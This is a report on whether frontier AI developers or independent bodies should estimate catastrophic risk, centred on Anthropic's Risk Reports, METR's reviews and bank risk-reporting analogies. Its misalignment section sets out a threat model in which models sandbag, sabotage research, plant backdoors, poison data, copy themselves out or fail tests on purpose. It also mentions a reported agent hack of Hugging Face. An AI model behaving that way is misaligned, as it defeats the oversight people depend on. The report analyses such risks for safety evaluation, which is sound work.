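# Who should estimate catastrophic risk from frontier AI: developers or independent bodies?

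## What counts as a risk estimate, and who produces one?

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic judged that there was a "very low" risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's case and agreed with the conclusion, but thought the evidence in the company's report was not enough to establish it.

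Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Frontier developers are the companies that build them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic publishes its judgements of catastrophic risk under a policy it wrote itself, and plans a new report every three to six months. Testing organisations, government institutes, forecasters, scientific panels and individual researchers outside these companies also publish judgements. Developers know their own systems best, but they also have the most to gain from a low estimate. Whether their self-interest is a bigger problem than outsiders' more limited knowledge depends a good deal on what is being estimated, and people use "risk assessment" to mean several different things.

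In this report, a risk estimate is a judgement of how likely a stated harm is over a stated period, expressed as a number, a range or a defined word. It is a self-estimate when the system's developer makes it. This definition of a risk estimate follows safety engineering, whose standards treat risk as the probability and severity of harm to people, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains. Those standards also separate assessing how large a risk is from deciding whether to accept it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does both. It rates four risks and then concludes that the company's continued development passes "a societal cost-benefit test", a conclusion that a reader could reject while accepting all four ratings.

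Published estimates often lack one of the elements. In its summary of findings, Anthropic gives ratings from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", with no percentage or period. Calibrated language, which assigns fixed probability ranges to words, would at least ensure that readers interpreted "very low" the same way. Estimates also differ in the harm they cover. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or lasting loss of human control, but there is no agreed threshold for that scale. Anthropic uses the term for existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and says it does not adopt the thresholds set by laws such as California's SB 53.

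### Tests, reviews, audits and estimates

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. One test in Anthropic's report uses virology questions with images, on which human experts score 22.1%. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report covers, scored 48.3%. Anthropic still rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". That rating is compatible with the score because the test measures knowledge, while the rating concerns attacks.

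In an external review, an outsider checks whether the developer's own argument supports its conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, calls this "confirmation". A reviewer might rerun the developer's tests, ask whether they measure what they should, or trace the reasoning from the results to the claim of safety. The Forum tells reviewers to look for flaws such as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. The reviewer need not produce a new risk estimate. METR went somewhat further in the opening case, because it drew on its own tests and the model's months in public use when it agreed with the developer's conclusion.

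Audits are broader than external reviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. The verification overlaps with external review. In the evaluation, an auditor checks whether the developer meets the standards, and can conclude that it does without knowing how likely a catastrophe is, since the standards may be too weak.

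Scoring a company's published safety policy is even further from estimating risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's policy 10% on whether it states its risk tolerance partly in probabilities, because the policy describes dangerous capabilities but attaches no probabilities to them. The 10% is a grade for the document, not the probability of any event.

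### From a test score to a probability of harm

Suppose a developer tests a new model on laboratory work with viruses, and the model outscores most trained biologists. To turn that result into a yearly probability of an epidemic, someone has to estimate who would misuse the model, how often they would try, how often they would succeed with and without its help, and how well the safeguards would block that help.

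Say that two people or small groups a year, worldwide, would make a serious attempt and would turn to this model. Without AI, 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds. With the model's full help, 5 in 1,000 do. The safeguards deny that help to nine attackers out of ten, who then carry on unaided. The yearly risk comes out as follows:

- without the model: 2 × 0.001 = 0.2%
- with the model and no safeguards: 2 × 0.005 = 1.0%
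- with the model and its safeguards: 2 × (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.005) = 0.28%

(Strictly, these are expected numbers of successful attacks per year, which are nearly the same as probabilities when the values are this small.) The safeguarded model adds 0.08 percentage points. With the same test score, it would add 0.4 points if the safeguards stopped only half of the attackers, or if they worked as first assumed but there were ten attempts a year instead of two.

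Published models have much the same structure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defines risk as the number of attacks per year, times the probability that an attack succeeds, times the expected harm from a successful attack. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of passing each stage of the attack, given that the attacker has passed the earlier ones. AI help at a single stage therefore raises the overall risk. If an attacker has several ways through a stage, a modeller who counts only one of them will understate the risk.

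*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) combines expert judgment with test results. Specialists estimate how many misuse attempts to expect, then use capability evaluations to judge how much the AI would help. A separate test measures how much effort it takes to get around the safeguards. Even a model built around test results therefore relies on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts and combining them, because no laboratory test can measure the number of would-be attackers.

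People who have the relevant knowledge also may not succeed in using it. Experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) pointed to uncertain biological data and to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire at the bench and that written questions mostly miss. In a trial closer to the real task, Anthropic gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Those using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, against 25% for those with only the internet. The first score was 2.53 times the second, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 for stronger protections, and every participant's plan still contained critical failures. Such a trial is better evidence than a quiz, but it still measures the quality of a plan and doesn't test whether anyone could carry it out.

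Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made this conversion for attacks by individuals or very small groups. If AI enabled a further 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, Righetti estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Part of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that the share of people outside specialist biology who would try at all is twice as high in the AI scenario. The added harm is about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion, which Righetti equates with "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety framework. This is far below the existential threats in Anthropic's definition of catastrophe. Anthropic cites Righetti's analysis when it writes that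 AI could materially raise the likelihood of such attacks, but it gives its own rating in words.

### One model, one company, the world

The invented example concerned a single model. A risk estimate can also cover everything one company does, or the risk to the world from AI as a whole. Headlines tend not to distinguish between these three.

A company's risk comes from all its activities, not only its newest product. Anthropic's report covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that it runs only internally. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company disclosed in August that it had an internal model apparently more powerful than its best known one and did not plan to release it. An estimate that covered only released models would omit that model, as well as the chance of model theft. Older models also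 complicate the estimate. Anthropic protects its weaker ones with lighter safeguards, so it isn't obvious from a ranking of capabilities which combination of model and safeguard carries more risk. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to assess one component and treat the result as if it covered the organisation.

Getting from company estimates to a global estimate is harder, because the companies' risks can't simply be added. Anthropic distinguishes between the "marginal" risk its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems and the "absolute" risk that would exist if every developer had models and practices like its own. Suppose five developers each release an equivalent of the invented model without safeguards. Any one of these models is enough to raise the yearly risk from 0.2% to 1.0%, since an attacker needs only one. Each developer could then truthfully put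 its marginal risk at about zero, because the other four models would still be available. The five estimates would sum to about zero, although the models together raise the risk by 0.8 percentage points.

The "absolute" figure avoids this, but it also doesn't measure the world's risk, because it describes a hypothetical industry in which every developer resembles the company making the estimate. Some actual developers may be more careless or have more capable models.

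A forecaster's probability of an AI catastrophe this century can't be converted into a risk estimate for a single developer. It covers systems that nobody has built yet, and perhaps companies that nobody has founded, so dividing it by the number of developers would be meaningless. Two forecasters could also give the same probability but disagree about which company contributes most to the risk.

All these estimates also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues write that an audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. Axios reported that Anthropic, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, raised its broad rating of misalignment risk (the risk that its models act on harmful aims of their own) from "very low" to "low" between its February and August reports.

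### Who produces what

The table gives the usual output of each kind of producer. There are exceptions in most rows.

| Producer | What it mainly produces | What the result is about |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Capability evaluations; self-estimates, such as those of Anthropic | One model at its release; one company's activity in periodic reports |
| Non-profit and commercial assessors | Capability evaluations and external reviews; now and then a risk judgement of their own | One model, or the activity of one or more companies |
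| Government institutes | Capability evaluations and tests of safeguards | Mostly one model |
| Forecasters and surveyed experts | Probabilities of a stated outcome by a stated date | Mostly the world |
| Scientific panels | Syntheses of the evidence and of how far researchers agree | The world |
| Independent modellers | Numerical estimates for one route to harm, such as that of Righetti | The world, if AI reaches a stated level of ability; one model, if its test results go in |

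Some producers contribute to others' estimates. Deloitte, a commercial firm, graded the plans in Anthropic's bioweapons trial, so it contributed to Anthropic's self-estimate rather than producing a separate one. Righetti had six subject experts and five superforecasters review the bioterrorism model and supply their own figures. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The best-known scientific panel in the field produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as mapping the existing consensus on risks and safety practices.

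Company-wide risk estimates seem to come mostly from the companies themselves. The closest outside equivalent is the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The exercise covered one kind of risk, and METR tried to avoid salient comparisons between the companies.

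### The five parts of independence

An independent estimate comes from a body that the developer does not own or control, and whose pay from the developer does not depend on the result. A body can meet this minimum and still depend on the developer in other ways, so it helps to ask separately who pays, who chooses the assessor, what the assessor may see, who controls publication, and who sets the question.

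Payment gets the most attention, largely because of credit ratings, where the seller of a bond pays the agency that rates it (the issuer-pays arrangement). METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, though AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. This support gives companies much less influence than a fee would, but they could still withdraw it.

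If the developer picks the assessor, it can go rating shopping, which means asking several assessors for a view and publishing only the most favourable. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to prevent this. Someone other than management could also choose the assessor. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the power to elect company directors, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 report, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so.

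Limited access is usually the main weakness of outside assessors. In the opening case, Anthropic gave METR a non-public supplement with details of a staff survey on which its conclusion largely rested. Anthropic had followed up with five employees whose first answers implied higher risk, but METR received only summaries of those exchanges, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to its internal tools, documents or staff, might have been able to check the exchanges directly.

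A developer's control over publication can undermine an otherwise independent assessment. Anthropic could redact sensitive material from METR's review and held a general veto over its publication. It made no redactions, and METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would probably have been noticed. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, the companies had no right to approve the final text, but they could redact information from the public report. Until they approved the use of their non-public information, they could also leave the exercise without any public announcement. METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Unannounced exits can also bias the findings, because if companies with worse results are more likely to leave, those that remain will look better than the industry as a whole.

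The last part, who sets the question, is easy to overlook. METR reviewed one of the four risk categories in Anthropic's report. Anthropic had chosen the categories and made the claim that METR reviewed. Mowshowitz thought it odd that the August report still left cyber risks out of its core threat models. A reviewer could check every argument in such a report without considering a harm that the developer had not listed. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of only validating the company's.

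These five can vary separately, and in practice some seem to trade off against each other. Righetti chose the question and needed no developer's permission to publish, but worked without any company's internal evidence. In the opening case, METR saw a good deal of internal evidence but accepted a veto as part of the arrangement.

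## How do developers judge their own risk?

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities in its models. For a long time, the policy worked mainly by requiring Anthropic to apply stronger safeguards when a model reached a stated capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes this arrangement for version 2.2. Version 3, from February 2026, keeps thresholds but adds Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must present its threat models, evidence, safeguards and risk analysis together, and review its past decisions.

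A Risk Report has no automatic consequences. Anthropic can publish a worse rating and still release a model, although the analysis feeds into that decision. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts the reports among the few commitments in the policy that seem to matter, along with a safety roadmap and the points at which executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto a big advance in capabilities. Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review, which doesn't oblige it to get a review of any particular report.

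### The misalignment argument, step by step

The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic rates the dangers of misalignment, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment case is the most formal, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes through its structure. The case covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model, Model 2, which Anthropic considers slightly more capable overall.

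In the threat model, an AI system uses its extensive access inside an organisation, on its own initiative, to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely later. Anthropic lists eight pathways. A model could hold back effort on safety research in general (sandbagging) or sabotage particular projects. It could plant backdoors in code, or poison training data, to help future misaligned models. It could copy itself onto outside computers or keep running undetected inside Anthropic. It could undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments.

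Honest mistakes and careless code don't count, which Mowshowitz thinks leaves out too much. He saw mostly incidental harm in the failures at OpenAI that led up to its agents' hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That harm included damage to OpenAI's own training process.

Anthropic defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that safeguards fail to prevent. It then sets aside harm through any pathway missing from its list, and harm from misalignment that a person or an AI engineered deliberately. The remainder, which it calls covered risk, comes from three types of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind that Anthropic already has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would show up across a broad range of inputs. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only under conditions narrow enough for training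 and testing to miss. For each type, the calculation is:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic supports most of these factors with a numbered claim.

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
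| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, jointly with harm (Claim 4) | Low, jointly with probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 1 is missing from the table because it isn't a factor in the formula, but most of the other claims depend on it. Anthropic words it as "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that the company relies on. Anthropic repeatedly argues that it would have seen signs of a particular kind of misalignment and has not, but this argument holds only if the models couldn't have hidden the signs. The direct evidence for Claim 1 is that the models do badly in tests of hidden reasoning and disguised action. Mowshowitz raises the possibility that a model with strong covert capabilities would recognise such tests and fail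 them on purpose, though he still thinks the claim is probably true for now.

On known misalignment, Anthropic argues that the misbehaviour it has seen came from models trying to do well at a task, and that it has seen no sign of a further aim. However, sandbagging is inherently hard to detect, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 and the UK's AI Security Institute when it published the report.

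Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", rests on four lines of evidence:

- Anthropic found no such misalignment in earlier models with similar training, which makes it "unlikely" in these two.
- When researchers deliberately trained a model to be misaligned, the results were easy to spot. From this Anthropic infers only "somewhat unlikely", and it became less confident after the Hugging Face hack.
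- It is "somewhat unlikely" that the particular training these models went through produced the problem without any sign of it at the time.
- The company's alignment assessment, a set of tests for misaligned behaviour, makes it "unlikely".

Anthropic considers itself only "somewhat likely" to prevent the catastrophe that would result if pervasive misalignment did exist (Claim 6). Mowshowitz rejects even this. He argues that misalignment that pervasive could only have survived by escaping detection, and a company can hardly contain a problem it hasn't detected. If he is right, the safety argument for this type depends almost entirely on Claim 3.

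The argument about context-dependent misalignment is similar, but Anthropic is less confident at each point because rarer behaviour is easier to miss. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough. For most of the harm that could start inside the company, Claim 5 then relies on a chain of four probable steps: a misaligned model would make several attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic is watching, Anthropic would notice at least one, and it would then stop the harm.

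Claims 7 and 8 cover the harm that Anthropic set aside. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient. The argument for it, as the LessWrong post summarises it, is that Anthropic tried hard to think of pathways and found these eight. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic designed its defences with these eight in mind, so good coverage of them is poor evidence about a pathway nobody thought of. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, because it would be difficult to do undetected and few people would want to do it.

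### Putting numbers on the words

Anthropic uses no numbers in its wording of the eight claims, and Mowshowitz notes that there is no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" either. This imprecision matters more because Anthropic has to combine a dozen or more judgements rather than make a single one.

Suppose a developer has three independent safeguards, each of which "probably" holds, and all three must hold to prevent a disaster. If "probably" means 0.7, the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If it means 0.9, the chance is 73%. Both are natural readings of "probably", but at 0.7 the system will most likely fail. With four steps, as in Claim 5, the range is 24% to 66%. (Each of those steps assumes that the one before it held, so the multiplication doesn't require independence.) If any one of the three safeguards were enough by itself, 0.7 each would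 give 97%. A reader therefore needs to know how the safeguards combine as well as what probability the developer means by "probably".

Claim 3 combines evidence rather than safeguards, so its conclusion can be stronger than any single line of evidence would support. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that the models have pervasive misalignment. Each line of evidence on its own would lower this to 20% where Anthropic writes "unlikely" and to 30% where it writes "somewhat unlikely". If the four lines are independent, together they lower it to about 1%, so "very unlikely" seems fair.

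But all four lines depend on Claim 1. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the models do have strong covert capabilities, in which case all four lines are worthless. The probability becomes 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 6%. Most of that comes from the case in which Claim 1 is false. These inputs are invented. Anthropic may have allowed for this shared dependence, but a reader can't tell from its wording.

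In the table, Anthropic also gives no rating for the harm that pervasive misalignment would do, which could be enormous. A "very low" probability therefore doesn't mean that probability times harm is low. In the other columns, "low" describes both an amount of harm and a share of harm, and there is no rule for multiplying these ratings.

Anthropic concludes from these claims that covered risk is very low. As a precaution, it nevertheless rated the overall risk "low", while writing that the arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz thinks "very low" can't be right on Anthropic's own terms, because Anthropic rates engineered misalignment "low" in Claim 8, and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. This assumes that "low" means the same thing in both ratings. Anthropic would presumably have noticed the inconsistency if it had used percentages.

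The coarse scale also hides how much the risk changes over time. In an October pilot report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from Anthropic's deployed models "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from a newer model, Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models". Because both assessments use the category "very low", readers can't tell whether the risk grew by a tenth or by a factor of ten.

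### The other two dangers

The numbers in the section on automated research measure capability. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, compared with the pace before AI assistance, that it can attribute to automation. It treats this as an early warning. The scenario that concerns it most is something like a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in effective scale within a year. In one test, models diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks that about 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. Anthropic writes that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood" of catastrophe.

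Anthropic gave a new risk rating for chemical and biological weapons and also revised an old one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company's classifiers, which block help with such weapons, had a gap in coverage from May 2025 until April 2026. The argument for Anthropic's February rating had depended on safeguards that weren't running everywhere, so the company retroactively raised that rating from "very low" to "low". Nobody outside the company could have known about the gap.

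Anthropic also reworded the thresholds for both dangers in August. For novel biological weapons, it now considers only whether AI can substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz accepts this as the main scenario but worries about the others. There may be good reasons for such changes, but a developer that sets its own threshold can move it, so "not reached" in two successive reports may refer to two different thresholds.

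### Limitations and internal review

Anthropic lists four limitations of its misalignment case. The models' covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes. Capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Models might recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. Anthropic deserves credit for identifying the right worries, the first of which would undo much of its argument if true. But it doesn't say how likely any of them is, so it is hard to tell how much they affected the rating.

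Several groups inside Anthropic check its risk assessments. The pilot report named two internal reviewers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. For the April assessment, an internal Stress-Testing Team could read the passages Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic now also holds a separate, much shorter review before staff start using a new model widely. This review consists mostly of discussions among the people responsible, and much of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model. For Model 2, Anthropic began with a limited internal deployment in places with better controls.

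The August report also contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model. One concern in the review is that training might have taught the models to do well in the alignment assessment without making them safer. This criticism is useful, but the review is far from independent because a Claude model was assessing an argument about Claude models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's outside view of the same argument, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

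### Categories and thresholds at other developers

The other large developers' frameworks mostly classify models by what they can do and require safeguards to match. The table shows the versions in force in December 2025, as described in METR's comparison, alongside Anthropic's Risk Reports.

| Developer | What it judges | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Likelihood and harm, by written argument | A graded word for the risk |
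| OpenAI | Capability in three areas | A category: High or Critical, if reached |
| Google DeepMind | Whether a model has reached a "Critical Capability Level" | Yes or no for each level |
| Meta | How much a model helps with a listed threat scenario | A category: moderate, high or critical |
| xAI | Quantitative measures, including benchmark scores | Yes or no at a numerical threshold |

None of the developers' frameworks produces a probability of catastrophe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model is rated High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is rated Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of producing a biological threat without human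 intervention. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework doesn't define this with a number, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

Google DeepMind's wording comes closer to a risk estimate. Its first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", and expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its amount. But the published finding would still only be whether a model has reached that level.

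Meta judges a model's risk by how far it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model could therefore stay below the threshold because a competitor's model already offers the same help. All estimates of marginal risk have this weakness. If a model reaches the critical level and Meta can't reduce the risk, Meta has committed to stopping development.

xAI relies more heavily on numbers than most, but these are still test scores, and a strict cut-off doesn't turn a score into a chance of harm.

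In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases would add the kind of reasoning in Anthropic's reports to OpenAI's categories, and would do so earlier, before the model exists. They wouldn't necessarily add a probability, because a safety case can state its conclusion in words.

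### What executives say for themselves

Some executives have been more willing than their companies to give numbers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast in October 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation might be between 10% and 25%. At an event in Washington in September 2025, he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in March 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was perhaps 10% or 20%.

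None of these figures has a published method, and none is a company estimate. They concern the future of AI as a whole, with no stated period, whereas Anthropic's "low" concerns particular models at a particular date, so Amodei could hold both views without contradiction. The figures do suggest that some people at the companies are willing to think in probabilities, and that the companies have some other reason for not giving any.

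### Is a number more honest than an argument?

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that developers' frameworks imply more confidence than is justified. The three are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI, but they write for themselves rather than for the institute. They reviewed five frameworks, all from March 2025 or earlier, and found that none provided for estimating any probabilities and that no developer stated how much remaining risk it would accept.

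Collman and colleagues mainly object that developers identify individual risks and never estimate the total. A developer that guards against every danger on its list has shown little about the dangers it didn't list. For example, Anthropic had left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't understand the capability well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that a well-supported claim that the risk was below some percentage would have justified the omission, but that a lack of understanding doesn't. They also object to treating test results as an upper limit on what a model can do, since a model may fail a test only because the testers didn't find the right method. They recommend that developers publish a number even if it is a guess, as NASA often does for catastrophic failures, so that others can challenge it.

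Part of this criticism is now out of date. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic tries to account for all misalignment risk, including risk from pathways it hasn't listed, and says where it might be wrong. But the criticism of the total still applies, because Claim 7, which covers all the unlisted pathways, has perhaps the weakest support of the eight claims.

The developers' best reply is that a written argument is more honest than a number they have no good way to produce. If Anthropic's own staff can't agree on how likely automated research is, publishing a figure of 2% would imply a consensus that doesn't exist. Microsoft makes a milder version of this point in its framework, defending qualitative thresholds on the grounds that the understanding of frontier risk is still young and changing. A written argument also gives critics more to examine. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment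 Safety Case*, by an author of Anthropic's pilot report, describes ending up with a few dozen small claims instead of three big ones. Mowshowitz could accept Claim 1, reject Claim 6 and explain why, which he couldn't have done with only a percentage.

This is a good argument against publishing only a number, or a number more precise than the evidence allows, but a much weaker one against publishing a range alongside the reasoning. Righetti did this for the yearly probability of an epidemic, with a range too wide to look falsely precise. Anthropic could publish the spread of its staff's answers if they disagree. It has already written misalignment risk as a product of three factors, and a range for each would show which claims it is least sure of and whether "low" risk follows from them.

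## How reliable are firms' estimates of their own risk?

A developer that published a range for every factor could still set all the ranges too low. It would have a motive to do so, because a high figure can delay a release, worry investors and invite regulation, while a low one does the developer no harm until something goes wrong. But only the developer has seen all the training data, unreleased models and internal incidents, such as the gap in Anthropic's bioweapons filters.

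The simplest form of bias is lying, where someone believes the risk is 1% and writes 0.3%. Fines and protection for whistleblowers can deter that. Motivated reasoning is probably more common. Staff check an alarming result three times and a reassuring one once, and they stop investigating when they reach an answer they find acceptable. Penalties for lying don't deter this, because everyone involved believes what they write.

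An estimate can also be too low when every individual reasons well, because of who works at the company. People who think its work is too dangerous tend not to join, or they leave, so the remaining staff are more optimistic than equally expert people elsewhere. The staff survey behind Anthropic's February conclusion on automated research could have this problem even if every answer was honest. (Selection could also work the other way, if a company attracts people because they worry about AI.)

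### Weighing bias against ignorance

Whether the developer's knowledge outweighs its bias depends on how large each is. The numbers in this example are invented. Estimates of rare events can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so it's convenient to measure errors on a log10 scale, where an error of 1 means the estimate is ten times the true value and an error of −0.5 means it is about a third of the true value.

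Suppose a developer has a bias of −0.5 and a spread of 0.3, the spread being the standard deviation of its estimates around their own average. An outsider has no bias but a spread of 0.8. If the true risk is 1% a year, the developer's estimates centre on 0.32% and mostly fall between 0.16% and 0.63%. The outsider's centre on 1%, but mostly fall anywhere between 0.16% and 6.3%. The typical error combines the two components:

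typical error = √(bias² + spread²)

| Who estimates | Bias | Spread | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| One outsider | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Average of four developers | −0.5 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Average of four independent outsiders | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

A single developer's estimate is closer to the truth than a single outsider's, and will remain so until better access reduces the spread of outsiders' estimates below about 0.58. Averaging helps outsiders much more, because the average of four outsiders' estimates has half the error of one, while averaging any number of developers' estimates does not reduce their shared bias of −0.5.

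This depends on the outsiders making independent errors, which is optimistic if they all read the same public documents and lack the same private ones. If half of the variance in their errors comes from shared causes, averaging four outsiders' estimates gives a typical error of 0.63, slightly larger than one developer's.

A reader who knew that the developer's bias was −0.5 could multiply its figure by about three to get the best estimate of all, with a typical error of 0.3. But nobody knows the size of a real developer's bias, and it may differ between companies. If two developers pose the same risk but have biases of −0.2 and −0.8, the first will report four times as much risk as the second.

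### Banks that calculate their own risk

Banks provide unusually good evidence on the size of this bias, because they report their own risk to regulators and their losses are on record. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its assets with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Under the first rules from the Basel Committee, an international body of bank regulators, all loans in a broad category needed the same share of capital, so holding safer loans within a category did not lower a bank's requirement. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models to calculate the capital each loan needed. Capital is expensive, so a bank saves money by reporting less risk. Much like an AI developer, such a bank has the best information about its own risk and a reason to prefer a low estimate.

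*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compares banks' estimates of their trading risk with their actual losses. Each bank reports a "value at risk", a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with accurate estimates should exceed its figure an average of 0.63 times a quarter, however risky its trading is. The sample covers 497 quarterly observations of some of the largest banks in the United States, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. Over the whole period, these banks exceeded their figures an average of 0.54 times a quarter, which is close to the expected rate. But the average was only 0.09 in 2002–2006, when they seem to have overstated their risk, and 1.52 in 2007–2009, during the financial crisis.

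Falling markets might explain that jump. To check, Begley and colleagues compared each bank with itself at other times, after removing shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, over twice the average number. Banks that are short of capital have the most to gain from a low risk estimate. The link was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress.

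Bad models could still produce this pattern if they happened to fail just after capital fell. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used a jump in the penalties at five breaches. Regulators place a bank with up to four breaches in the past year in a green zone, and a bank with five to nine in a yellow zone, where it faces more scrutiny and higher capital requirements. A bank that has just entered the yellow zone already faces many of those penalties, so it has less to lose from another breach than a bank with four. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. A bank with more breaches is somewhat more likely to have a bad model, but model quality probably doesn't change sharply enough between four breaches and five to explain that difference.

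Trading losses show up within days, but it can take years for defaults to expose a bad estimate of a loan's risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, avoided that wait by comparing banks' estimates for large loans that several banks share. Each bank reports the probability that the borrower will default, and these probabilities should be similar because the borrower is the same. Among 15 banks between 2010 and 2013, one bank's figures were on average 25% below the median for the same loans, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with a default probability 0.07 percentage points lower, compared with a median probability of about 0.7%.

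Plosser and Santos found that the link between low capital and low risk estimates also held within individual banks as their capital changed, which suggests that it doesn't just reflect some banks being more relaxed about risk. The link also held for banks that had arranged the loans and so couldn't easily stay out of them, which makes it less likely that banks with little capital were just joining only the loans they considered safe. It was stronger for loans to private companies, where there is less public information and banks have more discretion. An important limitation for anyone hoping to apply the method to AI developers is that it compares banks only with each other, so the median itself could be too low.

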